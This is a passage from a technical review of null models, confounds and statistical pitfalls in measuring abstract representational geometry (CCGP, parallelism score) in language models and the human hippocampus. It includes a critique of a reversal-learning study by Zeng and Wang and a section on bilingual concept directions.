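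Bernardi and colleagues shuffle the condition labels separately for each neuron as the baseline for both PS and decoding. This suits neurons recorded at different times, but in a language model it would also destroy the correlations between units, making the null too easy to exceed. Suppose the activations in a layer of 4,096 units vary mostly along about ten directions. With eight conditions, shuffling each unit separately gives PS values that rarely exceed 0.02, while shuffling whole activation vectors gives an average PS of about 0.10. A measured PS of 0.05 would be highly significant against the first null but below the average of the second.

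### Random geometry

Shuffled labels make a poor baseline for CCGP, because randomly located conditions can be easy to decode and can transfer well by luck. For example, suppose four condition means lie at random locations in five dimensions, with the two means in each pair 2.83 apart and noise of 0.5, as in the tetrahedron. The transfer formula of Yang and colleagues gives a transfer accuracy above 0.90 for about 18% of such arrangements. With shuffled labels and plenty of data, the accuracy would always be close to 0.50, so 0.90 would look decisive even though it is unremarkable for randomly located conditions.

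Bernardi and colleagues therefore compare CCGP with a geometric random model:

1. Draw a new mean for each of the eight conditions from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction.
2. Rescale the means so that the total variance between conditions matches the data.
3. Move each condition's cloud of trials to its new mean.
4. Permute the axes of each cloud separately, which rotates it but keeps its shape.
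5. Compute CCGP, and repeat with new means to get the spread around chance.

The null model keeps the real noise because a classifier trained with equal noise in all directions would be essentially the same as one trained on the means alone. Scoring above this model is evidence only against a random arrangement with the same signal variance and similarly shaped noise.

Step 1 is the weak point for language models. In thousands of dimensions, means drawn equally in every direction are almost perpendicular to each other, so their CCGP stays closer to 0.50 than it would if the means varied along only a few directions. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, whatever the variable. Drawing the random means from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations would be a fairer test, though this is a suggestion and not an established procedure.

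A researcher can also start from the opposite assumption, that the variables do not interact, as when comparing shattering dimensionality with that of a perfect cube. Rejecting that null may be weak evidence about language. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on an artificial language and split their activations into separate effects and an interaction. Even when the language contained no interaction, networks with a nonlinear activation function often developed one. Its confidence interval excluded zero in 45% of runs, against an expected 5%, but its median share of the representation at the widest layer was only 0.0056. The size of an interaction is therefore more informative than its statistical significance.

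### Testing the permutation null

For both CCGP and PS, Zeng and Wang randomly reorder the columns of each condition's matrix of sampled activations, using a different order for each condition. If unit 12 carries context in every condition, the permutation moves that signal to unit 803 in one condition and unit 77 in another. They then recompute the scores with the same splits and classifier. *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex* uses a similar null, permuting the identities of cells between two environments to test whether the same cells stay correlated. To test the narrower claim that grid cells generalize better than place cells, it also uses place cells as a baseline.

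Permuting the dimensions removes every kind of shared structure at once. Beating this null shows that the conditions have something in common, but the named variable need not be it. A small example makes the problem concrete. Suppose a layer has eight conditions (truth, polarity and topic) and represents only one thing, whether a statement meets at least two of the three criteria "true", "affirmative" and "about a city". The condition means are at +1 or −1 on one axis, with noise of 0.5. Truth agrees with this rule in six of the eight conditions, and the consequences for CCGP, with three training conditions per side, are:

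| Dichotomy | Number | CCGP |
|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | 1 | 0.98 |
| Dichotomies that agree with the rule in six conditions, including truth, polarity and topic | 16 | 0.74 |
| Dichotomies that agree with it in four conditions | 18 | 0.26 |

All three named variables appear to be abstract, but the layer represents none of them as such. A null that scrambles the conditions cannot reveal this. Scoring all 35 dichotomies does, because an unnamed one scores highest. Bernardi and colleagues recommend the 35 scores for this kind of comparison but warn against treating them as a null distribution. The dichotomies overlap, and their scores are all computed from the same activations. In the example, the scores average exactly chance, yet 17 of them are well above it for a single reason.

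Zeng and Wang usually permute the dimensions after principal component analysis (PCA), which causes a separate problem. After PCA, the first few components hold much of the variance. The permutation scatters these large components across the axes, so they seldom line up between conditions, whereas in real activations they always do, even for unrelated variables.

To estimate the size of the effect on PS, suppose PCA keeps 100 components, but the variance is as concentrated as if it were spread over ten. With eight conditions, 95% of permuted data sets would have a PS below about 0.09. Random condition means with the original, concentrated variances would average about 0.10, so they would exceed that threshold around half the time instead of 5%. CCGP should be affected less, because Zeng and Wang z-score the components before training the classifier. This is an inference from how the null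 works, not a result from their paper. Randomly flipping the sign of each component in each condition might fix the problem, because it breaks up shared directions but leaves the large components in place.

### The best of 24 pairings

Taking the best pairing of the conditions, as both Bernardi and colleagues and Zeng and Wang do, raises the PS of random data by an amount that depends on the number of dimensions. A fixed pairing of random means has an expected score of zero. In D equally important dimensions, the expected score of the best pairing is close to 0.40/√D for four conditions and 0.27/√D for eight, slightly more for eight conditions when D is small. The approximate averages are:

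| Dimensions | One fixed pairing | Best of 2 pairings (four conditions) | Best of 24 pairings (eight conditions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The bias is smaller with 24 pairings than with two. With eight conditions, each score averages six cosines, which reduces chance variation, and all 24 pairings use the same eight means, so their scores are correlated.

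The bias also raises the significance threshold. With eight conditions in 50 dimensions, the 95th percentile of PS is about 0.10 for a fixed pairing and 0.13 for the best one. D in these formulas is closer to the participation ratio than to the number of units, so a wide layer with a few dominant directions can give results like those in the first row of the table.

Fixing the pairs in advance removes the bias. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022) does this for brain scans of people following combinations of rules. It compares two rules only across tasks whose other rules are identical, and gets its null distribution by shuffling labels 1,000 times within each type of rule.

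### Many dichotomies and many layers

Testing 35 dichotomies at the 5% level gives 1.75 false positives on average if none has any structure. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 83%. Zeng and Wang use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It sorts the 35 p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/35, and declares the first k results significant.

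This correction needs many null data sets. With B = 100, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0099, so the procedure accepts either none of the dichotomies or at least seven. Accepting a single one requires B to be at least 699. Naming the variables of interest beforehand reduces the number of null data sets needed. Bernardi and colleagues had pre-registered their interest in context, value and action, and for three tests a Bonferroni correction (dividing 0.05 by three) needs only 59.

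Choosing the layer with the best score is another hidden form of multiple testing. For scores that compare two networks, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the expected maximum of M null scores can exceed the null average by an amount of order σ√(log M), where σ describes the spread of the scores. Calibrating each pair of layers and then taking the maximum still leaves the result inflated. They instead apply the same shuffle to all the layers, take the maximum again and repeat, so that the null includes the search for the best layer. The same method works for the highest CCGP among 32 layers. Researchers can also fix the layer in advance. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, has no primary result that depends on a layer chosen after seeing the scores.

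### How weak nulls mislead

Gröger and colleagues also found that a similarity score can be far from zero for unrelated data. One popular score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), measures how similarly two networks arrange the same set of inputs. For unrelated activations, its expected value grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. If two networks' activations were unrelated and each had 4,096 independent dimensions of equal variance, CKA on 1,024 inputs would be about 0.8.

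They applied their correction to a well-known claim that vision and language models become more alike as they improve. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a score based on how much each input's nearest neighbours overlap between the two models. That score's expected value for unrelated data is only k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs. The correction weakened one result and left the other intact, which is good evidence that it does more than make every test harder.

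In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) used an automated system built on a language model to test 141 hypotheses about the geometry of models trained on gene activity, mainly scGPT. Many of the tests measured how much a geometric feature improved the AUROC for predicting which genes regulate which. At least 15 hypotheses showed gains above 0.03 that vanished under strict controls. One feature gave an average gain of 0.079, and its gain was positive in all 24 tests, but it did not exceed the 95th percentile of the null in any of the six combinations of tissue and data split.

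Kendiukhov ranks the null models by strictness. The weakest permutes the features of each gene separately, much as Zeng and Wang permute dimensions in each condition. Loops in the arrangement of genes were significant against this null in at least 11 of 12 layers in every tissue, but in none of 24 tests against a null that rewired the links between neighbouring genes while keeping the number of links per gene. A stricter null for other hypotheses shuffles labels only among gene pairs with similar co-activity and numbers of neighbours. One distance measure's gain shrank from 0.017 to 0.008 against this null and lost significance in two of three tissues.

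Fewer than 15 hypotheses passed the strictest test, which required a result to exceed the highest 95th percentile among all the nulls. That test probably also rejects some real structure, especially since some nulls had only 20 to 24 replicates, too few to estimate a 95th percentile precisely. For CCGP and PS, this shows only that a large effect that repeats across data sets can still come from a confound that also repeats across them.

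### Confounds in text

Shared words are the most obvious confound. If "France" appears mostly in true statements, a probe can use the word to predict truth in any condition with the same imbalance. The bias can also lower a score. In the running example, "France" appears in the true affirmative statement and the false negated one, so a probe that learned country names from one type of statement would score below chance on the other. Researchers can control for this by using each name equally often in true and false statements within every condition, and by testing on names absent from training. Kendiukhov split the data this way for genes. Zeng and Wang drew new pseudowords for each session so that the meanings of familiar words couldn't help, although the same four words recur throughout a session.

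Length and token position also differ between conditions, since "not" adds a token. If the extra token shifts all negated activations by the same vector, it can lower the CCGP of truth but not its PS. If false statements are longer in every condition, length adds to the coding direction and can raise both scores. Matched templates remove most of the difference. For example, "Paris is indeed in France" has as many words as "Paris is not in France". A probe given only the token count can test whether the remaining difference is predictive.

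In tasks with a running record, the recent history may reveal the variable being decoded. Zeng and Wang's models read every earlier trial as a line with the stimulus, the correct response and the outcome. Once the rules are familiar, a single line is enough to identify the hidden context. Zeng and Wang suggest that this record explains why context was easy to decode even before the next stimulus appeared. A baseline probe that receives only the last few lines would show how much of the score those lines alone can explain.

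Neighbouring trials also share nearly all their text, so consecutive trials may have almost identical activations even when their conditions differ. A classifier could therefore recognize the block of trials instead of the context. Holding out whole blocks would test this possibility, but neither Zeng and Wang's cross-validation nor their CCGP splits do so. For the null, the researcher can shuffle context labels among whole blocks, following Gröger and colleagues' advice that permutations should preserve the dependence within groups of samples.

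A statement's topic can predict its label. If 80% of the statements about cities are true and 80% of those about animals are false, a probe that detects only the topic is 80% accurate. Shuffling labels across the whole data set gives a baseline of 50%, which makes the probe appear to detect truth. Shuffling within each topic keeps the imbalance, so the baseline is also 80%. Balancing true and false statements within each topic is better, because a probe that detects only the topic would otherwise also score well on CCGP across polarity.

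A few dimensions with large variance can almost entirely determine a cosine. Recomputing PS without the top few components, and again after whitening, shows how much the result depends on them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes random rotations of the activations among its suggested nulls, but applying the same rotation to all conditions would not help here, because it leaves PS unchanged.

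### Untrained models

An untrained model can check for several of these cues at once. It has the same tokenizer and architecture as the trained model, and its activations still reflect differences in words and length, but it has not learned that Paris is in France. If truth has a high CCGP in such a model, the texts must contain a surface cue.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares BERT with 100 copies that have random weights. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat chance at every layer of the trained model, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. The other layers can still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and passes through random layers.

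Randomizing everything except the embeddings separates the information in the embeddings from what the layers add. In Pythia-160M, a linear probe on the embeddings of place names explained about 45% of the variance in their coordinates. The probe explained about 38% after random layers, and significantly more after the trained model's final layers. An untrained model therefore gives a baseline for what training contributes. It does not test the arrangement of the conditions, so it can complement the random geometry but not replace it.

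### A procedure

1. Before computing any score, write down the conditions, the named variables, the token position, the layers and the pairs of conditions for PS.
2. Write the texts from matched templates, with equal numbers in each condition. Balance names and topics across the labels, and reserve some names for testing.
3. Measure decoding accuracy within each condition, with labels shuffled among examples that match on the other variables. A low CCGP means little if a condition contains no readable information.
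4. Report CCGP for every split as well as the average, with the AUROC alongside the accuracy.
5. Compute PS with fixed pairs, and correct the lengths of the coding directions for sampling error. Houghton and colleagues estimate the size of an effect from the dot product of two estimates made on separate halves of the data, because independent errors cancel on average. The same trick works for the squared lengths in a cosine. For the flat square in 4,096 dimensions with 100 texts per condition, it would bring the estimated PS from 0.16 to about 1, give or take 0.15.
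6. Compare both scores with random geometries that have the covariance of the real activations. Run every null data set through the whole analysis, including PCA, z-scoring, the choice of layer and any maximum over pairings. Use at least 699 null data sets to test all 35 dichotomies.
7. Plot all the dichotomies. If an unnamed one scores higher than the named variable, check how many conditions they have in common.
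8. Repeat the analysis on an untrained model, on a probe that receives only the suspected cue, and without the largest components.
9. Resample whatever the claim is meant to cover. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) distinguishes generalizing to new measurements, to new subjects and to new conditions. For text, resampling sentences supports a claim about more sentences from the same templates, while a claim about negation in general requires resampling the templates, and a claim about language models requires several models.

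## A reversal-learning task given to language models

Zeng and Wang's study is the most direct application of these measures to language models. They adapted a task that neuroscientists had used to compare activity in the human hippocampus between sessions where people inferred a hidden rule and sessions where they did not. Zeng and Wang conclude that a similar geometry appears in language models when they infer the rule, and that it helps them do so.

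### Recordings from the human hippocampus

Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, recorded neurons in 17 people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate their seizures. The task resembled the one Bernardi and colleagues gave to monkeys. In each session, a patient learned by trial and error whether to press left or right for each of four images, and a correct answer earned 25 or 5 cents. Two contexts alternated without warning every 15 to 32 trials, and each switch reversed the correct button for all four images.

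After a switch, a patient who relearns each image separately will make four errors, while one who has understood the structure needs only one error to reverse all four answers, including those for images not yet shown in the new context. In *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Stefano Fusi compares this inference to flying from New York to London and knowing which way to look before crossing any road in Britain.

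*A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations*, a doctoral thesis (Courellis, 2025), gives the full account. Patients completed 42 sessions, and the researchers discarded six because the patient did no better than chance even on ordinary trials. In 22 of the remaining 36, called inference-present sessions, accuracy was above chance on the first new image after the initial error. In the other 14, called inference-absent sessions, patients learned the answers but did not reverse them all at once.

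The 494 hippocampal neurons carried similar amounts of information in both groups. Classifier accuracy was 0.76 with inference and 0.73 without for telling two images apart, and 0.67 with inference and 0.63 without for identifying the context for a given image. Neither difference was significant. But with inference, classifiers for context transferred better from one image to another, classifiers for images transferred better between contexts, and the parallelism score (PS) rose for both. This was partly because, when the context changed, single neurons tuned to the images shifted their firing in the same direction for more of the four images. Their consistency rose from 1.8 without inference to 2.9 with it, on a scale from 0 (half up, half down) to 4 (all in the same direction).

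On error trials, the parallelism score of context was no longer significantly above chance. Before the image appeared, the hippocampus represented context abstractly only in sessions where the patient made inferences. The anterior cingulate cortex also represented context at that stage, though more weakly. In the ventral temporal cortex, a visual area, classifiers for images transferred well between contexts whether or not the patient made inferences.

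The groups contain different patients and different neurons, so something other than inference could explain the difference between them. A smaller comparison within patients helps with this. After the first session, the experimenter told every patient to notice which images went together. Five patients began to make inferences in the second session, and context became abstract in their hippocampus, although its cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) was only just significant (p = 0.047). Four patients still made no inferences, and their neurons showed no sign of context. Instructions alone were therefore not enough, but with so few patients the comparison is only suggestive. *The shape of our thoughts* points out that the monkeys in the earlier study had trained extensively before their recordings, so that study could not show how such a geometry emerges.

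### The task as text

Zeng and Wang replaced the images with four pseudowords, such as "baf", "teq", "zir" and "dru", and the rewards with $25 and $5. A wrong answer earns $0. Each session has up to 320 trials in 10 to 16 blocks, and the hidden context changes between blocks. Each completed trial becomes a line of text, such as "baf left $25". For the next trial, they add only the new pseudoword and check whether "left" or "right" is the more probable next token. They ran 30 sessions on each of 11 open-weight models, four Llama and seven Qwen2.5. They tested commercial models only on behaviour, because those models' activations are not available.

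The text version differs from the human task in that the next line of the prompt always gives the correct response and its reward, whatever the model answers. The prompt therefore never includes the model's own mistakes or a $0 reward. A switch appears only as a line that contradicts earlier ones, such as "baf right $25" after a run of "baf left $25".

This makes a shortcut possible, in which a model finds an earlier block that contains the new line and copies the answer that the current pseudoword had there. The model would reverse all four answers after one line, as a patient does after one error, with no general notion of a context. Zeng and Wang found that attention went mostly to recent lines. Sessions in which attention shifted more around a switch also tended to have higher context scores, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.44. These correlations do not show whether the models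 copied answers or used a more abstract method.

### Which sessions count as inference

The model must first score above chance on the trials just before each switch, which shows that it has learned the answers. Zeng and Wang then look at the first trial after each switch with a different pseudoword from the one that revealed the switch. They label the session inference-present if accuracy on these trials, pooled over the session, is significantly above 50% by a one-sided binomial test, and inference-absent otherwise.

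A session of 10 to 16 blocks has only 9 to 15 switches, so the test is strict. A session with 15 switches needs at least 12 correct answers to pass. A model that is right 75% of the time would fail more than half of such sessions, so the inference-absent group probably includes many sessions with some inference. This should make the two groups look more alike than they would if the sessions were sorted perfectly.

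The test also guarantees some of the resemblance between models and people. Zeng and Wang describe how accuracy in inference-present sessions collapses at the switch and recovers on the next trial, to over 90% in people and about 80% in models. But a session must have an accuracy of at least 77% on that next trial to be included in this group, so the rapid recovery results from the selection. The informative result is how many sessions qualify.

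Among the open-weight models, 16.2% did, or about 53 of 328. The share rose steeply with model size (r = 0.83 with the logarithm of the parameter count). It was higher among the commercial models and higher still among the 41 human participants, recruited online. But Zeng and Wang had excluded 17 people whose overall accuracy was below 80%. Someone who relearns each pseudoword separately makes at least four errors per block after a switch, which limits accuracy to about 83% in an average block of 23.5 trials. A few lapses would then be enough for exclusion. The models faced no such cutoff, so the comparison exaggerates any human advantage.

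### Context scores in the models

To analyze the geometry, Zeng and Wang kept only trials that the model answered correctly. For each trial, they concatenated the intermediate layers' activations from just before the response into one vector, then scaled all the vectors to the same length. Context, response and reward define the eight conditions. Within a context, each pseudoword has a different combination of response and reward, so each condition also corresponds to one pseudoword in one context. They computed the scores for all 35 dichotomies before and after the new pseudoword appeared in the prompt.

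| Score for context | Stage | Inference absent | Inference present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | Before the pseudoword | 0.895 | 0.921 |
| CCGP | Before the pseudoword | 0.884 | 0.911 |
| PS | Before the pseudoword | 0.598 | 0.702 |
| Decoding accuracy | After the pseudoword | 0.728 | 0.861 |
| CCGP | After the pseudoword | 0.576 | 0.666 |
| PS | After the pseudoword | 0.468 | 0.549 |

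After the pseudoword, CCGP for context was 0.090 higher in inference-present sessions (95% confidence interval 0.049 to 0.130), and PS for context was 0.081 higher (0.048 to 0.114). Only context increased on both measures. Response became easier to decode but less parallel, and both CCGP and PS fell for reward.

The difference was largest in the top third of the layers, where decoding accuracy rose from 0.701 to 0.881, CCGP rose by 0.155 and PS by 0.064. In the middle third, decoding accuracy hardly changed (0.708 and 0.711). Zeng and Wang describe the higher layers as a "hippocampal-like functional band".

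Large models produced most of the inference-present sessions, and they may also have higher context scores for other reasons, such as wider layers. Zeng and Wang's permutation test shuffles the group labels across all sessions, so it cannot separate the effect of inference from that of model size. Shuffling the labels only among sessions from the same model would separate them. The problem may be modest, since model size did not correlate significantly with context CCGP (0.49) or context PS (0.40) after the pseudoword, but with only 11 models these correlations are very imprecise.

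One of their checks compares correct and error trials within inference-present sessions. Context geometry was weaker on error trials, especially as measured by PS. This comparison avoids most of the confound with size, but the result has another possible explanation. Errors are likely just after a switch, when nearly all the text still comes from the old context. The activations may then represent the old context in a perfectly regular way but score badly because the researcher has labelled them with the new one. Labelling each trial by the context that fits the model's answer would test this.

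Keeping only correct trials probably biases the comparison against Zeng and Wang's hypothesis. Inference-absent sessions lose many of the trials right after a switch, when the text gives the least evidence of the new context. Inference-present sessions keep more of these trials and still have higher context scores.

### The effect of the pseudoword on CCGP

The pseudoword is the last thing the model reads before it answers, and its identity could be decoded almost perfectly from each third of the layers. This matters for the CCGP of context because the splits often hold out different pseudowords from the two contexts.

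Suppose a layer represents the pseudoword but not the context. Call the pseudowords A, B, C and D. If a split holds out D from context 1 and C from context 2, the training set contains C only in context 1 and D only in context 2. The classifier learns that C means context 1 and D means context 2, so it misclassifies both held-out conditions. This happens in 12 of the 16 splits. In the other four, the same pseudoword is held out from both contexts, and the classifier performs at chance. The average CCGP is therefore about 0.13, below the usual chance level of 0.5.

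Zeng and Wang's results for base models fit this explanation, with a context CCGP of 0.29 in the lowest third of the layers. Even decoding accuracy was below 0.5 in these layers, at 0.346 without inference and 0.449 with it. Cross-validation can similarly push accuracy below 0.5, because if the trials held out for one pseudoword come mostly from context 1, those left for training come mostly from context 2. The reported increase of 0.103 is therefore not evidence that inference made context readable in these layers.

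A strong pseudoword signal can lower CCGP even if context is perfectly parallel. Suppose that changing the context always shifts the activations by the same vector, at right angles to all differences between pseudowords. A difference-of-means classifier then fails on the 12 unmatched splits once the distance between pseudowords is more than √3 (about 1.7) times the distance between contexts. Zeng and Wang used a support vector machine, which is less prone to this failure but can still start to rely on the pseudowords when noise makes the contexts overlap.

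Their second grouping, by pseudoword and context, largely avoids the problem. It shows how well context transfers between pseudowords and how well pseudoword identity transfers between contexts:

| Score, all layers together | Inference absent | Inference present |
|---|---|---|
| Context, decoding accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Context, CCGP across pseudowords | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Context, PS across pseudowords | 0.407 | 0.495 |
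| Pseudoword, decoding accuracy | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Pseudoword, CCGP across contexts | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Pseudoword, PS across contexts | 0.966 | 0.954 |

These results are better evidence that the models represent context in a way that applies to any pseudoword. Much of this arrangement exists without inference, since the context CCGP in the top third of the layers was 0.814 in inference-absent sessions, compared with 0.916 in inference-present ones.

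### Context before the pseudoword appears

Before the pseudoword appeared in the prompt, the context CCGP was close to 0.90 even in inference-absent sessions. At this stage CCGP measures little more than decoding accuracy, so the high score is not good evidence of a highly abstract representation.

The labels refer to the coming trial, whose pseudoword the program draws at random. The model has no information yet about which pseudoword will appear, and decoding its identity from these activations was close to chance. The four conditions within a context are therefore almost random samples of the same trials. Holding one out is like holding out any other quarter of the data, which explains why CCGP (0.884 and 0.911) nearly equals decoding accuracy (0.895 and 0.921).

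PS has the same limitation. If the conditions within a context are random samples, the four coding directions are noisy estimates of a single vector, and the true PS is 1. The measured value is then roughly

PS ≈ D² / (D² + E²)

where D is the distance between the two contexts and E² is the average squared error in estimating a coding direction from 15 trials per condition. A rise from 0.598 to 0.702 would mean that D² grew by about 60% relative to the error. Context was easier to read in inference-present sessions, but these scores cannot show that it had a more consistent direction.

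The recent text reveals the context, so the models can have a strong context signal and still fail to use it on the first trial after a switch. This result fits Zeng and Wang's view that inference depends on more than whether the information is present.

### Why the response needs an interaction

Two of the four stimuli share one answer and the other two share the opposite answer, and a change of context reverses both. The correct response is therefore the exclusive-or (XOR) of context and stimulus pair. As on the flat square, a linear probe could not decode this response from a completely factorized geometry, where a layer encodes only context and stimulus pair, with no interaction between them.

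A language model predicts its next token by applying a linear operation to the final activation, so it has to compute the interaction before that step. This may be why the response became easier to decode but less parallel in inference-present sessions. Zeng and Wang also found that removing the directions that encode the pseudoword, response and reward partly restored the CCGP and PS for context, while removing the same number of random directions did not. They infer that the model keeps the context but mixes it with the information used for the decision.

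Similarly, in the human recordings, the hippocampus represented both context and stimulus pair in an abstract format, and average decoding accuracy over all 35 dichotomies also rose, from 0.57 without inference to 0.62 with it. Courellis notes that a high CCGP for stimulus pair necessarily pushes the CCGP for response below chance. A low CCGP for response therefore doesn't mean that the system lacks information about the answer.

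### Fine-tuning on the task

Zeng and Wang also trained the models, to see whether inference and geometry change together. Both experiments used low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model while its original weights stay fixed. One experiment trained the models to predict responses and rewards in new sessions of the task. The other, called GeoStruct, trained only the geometry.

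| Models | Inference-present sessions | Accuracy on the first inference trial |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 16.2% | 0.45 |
| Trained to predict the task text | 76.1% | 0.77 |
| Trained with GeoStruct | 43.2% | 0.63 |

Training the models to predict the text raised the decoding accuracy of context from 0.750 to 0.869, its CCGP from 0.591 to 0.666 and its PS from 0.481 to 0.638. The evaluation used pseudowords that were not in the training data, so the models had not simply memorized answers for particular words. Training left out the trial that reveals each switch, which no model could predict.

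But it did include the trials that followed, on which a model has to apply the new context to other pseudowords, so the models practised the inference that the test measures. Zeng and Wang also chose the best checkpoint by accuracy on such trials. The experiment is good evidence that learning this task makes context more decodable and more parallel, but it does not show that the geometry caused the improvement, because a model that tracks the context better for any reason may have higher scores.

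### Training only the geometry

GeoStruct addresses the causal question more directly. It averages the activations at each pseudoword within each of the eight conditions. It then computes the difference between the averages for each of the four pairs of conditions that differ only in context, and adds a penalty when these differences point in different directions. It does the same for response and reward. The model's predictions improve even though it is not trained to predict "left" or "right".

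The improvement depended on which layers received the training:

| Layers trained with GeoStruct | Gain on the first inference trial | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower third | 0.048 | 0.015 to 0.083 |
| Middle third | 0.166 | 0.118 to 0.223 |
| Higher third | 0.206 | 0.146 to 0.272 |
| All | 0.178 | 0.120 to 0.249 |

Training the lower third of the layers left the context scores in higher layers almost unchanged. Training the higher third raised PS there to about 0.87. Since GeoStruct optimizes nearly the same quantity as PS, that increase only confirms that the training worked. The behavioural improvement matters more, because changing the activations altered the model's answers without training on those answers directly.

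The weakness is that GeoStruct sorts each activation by its true context, response and reward, and these labels contain the solution to the task. The model has to infer which context it is in to make the difference between contexts consistent, and it has to infer the correct answer to make the difference between responses consistent. The adapters may have helped because they taught the model to extract this information from the text, regardless of the geometry used to represent it.

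GeoStruct also allows geometries that are not factorized, because its loss does not require context, response and reward to have separate directions. If all three variables shifted the activations along one line by different amounts, every set of differences would be perfectly parallel and the penalty would be zero.

A better control would train the same layers to make context linearly decodable without rewarding parallel directions. If that improved inference as much as GeoStruct did, the benefit would come from the labels. Another control would apply GeoStruct with the context labels shuffled among blocks, to measure the effect of making activations more regular without giving the model information about which context is active. Zeng and Wang report neither comparison. Their experiment supports a causal role for context information in the higher layers, but it provides much weaker evidence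 for parallelism in particular.

### How close is the match to the hippocampus?

Zeng and Wang conclude that there is a "deep isomorphism" between inference in people and in language models, though they also acknowledge differences before the stimulus appears. The main results are:

| Measurement | Human hippocampus | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Context after the stimulus, without inference | CCGP not above chance | CCGP 0.576, or 0.754 across pseudowords |
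| Context after the stimulus, with inference | CCGP above chance | CCGP 0.666, or 0.850 across pseudowords |
| Context before the stimulus | Abstract only with inference | CCGP 0.884 without inference, 0.911 with it |
| Stimulus identity across contexts | Transfers better with inference | Transfers almost perfectly in both groups |

In both the hippocampus and language models, the context signal transfers better between stimuli when inference succeeds. In the hippocampus, this signal is abstract only when inference succeeds, whereas in language models it is already abstract without successful inference and becomes stronger with it. The models' representation of stimulus identity is more like that of the ventral temporal cortex, which transferred well between contexts whether or not inference succeeded.

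The comparison between higher layers and the hippocampus is also loose. The model must use context to answer correctly, so context should be readable in later layers whether or not the model resembles a brain. In the lower layers, the pseudoword dominates the activation and lowers the context scores. These two effects could produce much of the observed increase with depth. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of claimed parallels between language models and brains, concludes that such work is "productive only with neuroscience-grade controls". A comparison with untrained models would be especially useful here.

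### Related studies

No one appears to have independently replicated Zeng and Wang's experiment, but other studies have used the same scores for different questions. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses PS to test whether the vector from one concept to another keeps its direction across conditions, averaging over all pairs of concepts. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* compares people with artificial networks on 64 contexts, a much broader test of generalization than two contexts that reverse each other's answers.

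The closest evidence on hidden states comes from *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which gave six open models sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. These are processes that move between unobserved states and emit symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. One can calculate the probability of each state from the symbols so far. Linear probes on the activations explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in these probabilities at the best layer. Patching and steering the part of the activations that the probes identified kept the models' predictions about as good as before, while control interventions made them much worse.

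Zeng and Wang's task also has a hidden state that occasionally changes, so a model could represent the probability of each context instead of a definite choice. Just after a switch, its activations might lie between the two contexts, and a classifier with only two labels would count some of these points as errors. Balcells and colleagues found that language models can track hidden states in other tasks, but they did not measure CCGP or PS, so their results do not show whether context probabilities have the same direction for every stimulus. The best layer ranged from early to late across their models and processes, so a concentration in the higher layers may not be general.

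## Word pairs: is a concept the same shift for every word?

A bilingual dictionary provides far more conditions than a laboratory task with eight. Each word is a condition that combines one meaning with one language. "Water" and "agua" share a meaning but belong to different languages, as do "dog" and "perro". Subtracting the activation for "agua" from the activation for "water" gives a coding direction for language, and every other pair gives its own. The parallelism score (PS) compares these directions, and cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) comes from testing a probe on pairs it was not trained on. The dictionary fixes the pairs, so nobody has to search for the best pairing.

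### Bilingual concepts in Gemma 4

Yang and colleagues computed PS for 18 bilingual concepts, such as English–Spanish, in Gemma 4 E2B, a 35-layer model. Each concept had 80 pairs of common words, which gave 3,160 cosines between pairs' differences. They gave the model each word in isolation and took the activation at its last token. At the final layer PS averaged 0.207, equivalent to an angle of 78 degrees between two pairs' differences. Yet logistic regression trained on 40 of the pairs identified the language of words in the other 40 with 94.4% average accuracy.

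Such a low cosine is enough because the probe learns from many pairs at once. Suppose that each difference is 2(u + wᵢ), where u is the same for all pairs and wᵢ is particular to pair i and at right angles to everything else. The cosine between two differences is then

‖u‖² / (‖u‖² + ‖w‖²)

At a cosine of 0.207, the individual part of each difference, w, is almost twice as long as the shared part, u. But when the probe averages 40 differences, the shared part remains and the individual parts mostly cancel because they point in unrelated directions. About 91% of the squared length of the average therefore lies along u.

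The noise of the running example shows what this does to accuracy. Let u have length 1, and let the midpoints of the pairs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. For a difference-of-means probe with its threshold at the overall midpoint, the results are:

| Pairs used for training | Cosine between the probe and a new pair's difference | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 82% |
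| 5 | 0.34 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 96% |
| 40 | 0.43 | 97% |
| no limit | 0.45 | 98% |

PS is 0.207 in every row.

Some studies report the cosine between each difference and the average difference, which gives a higher number for the same data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) does this for steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, derive the conversion for N differences scaled to the same length:

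average cosine with the mean direction = √(1/N + (N − 1)/N · PS)

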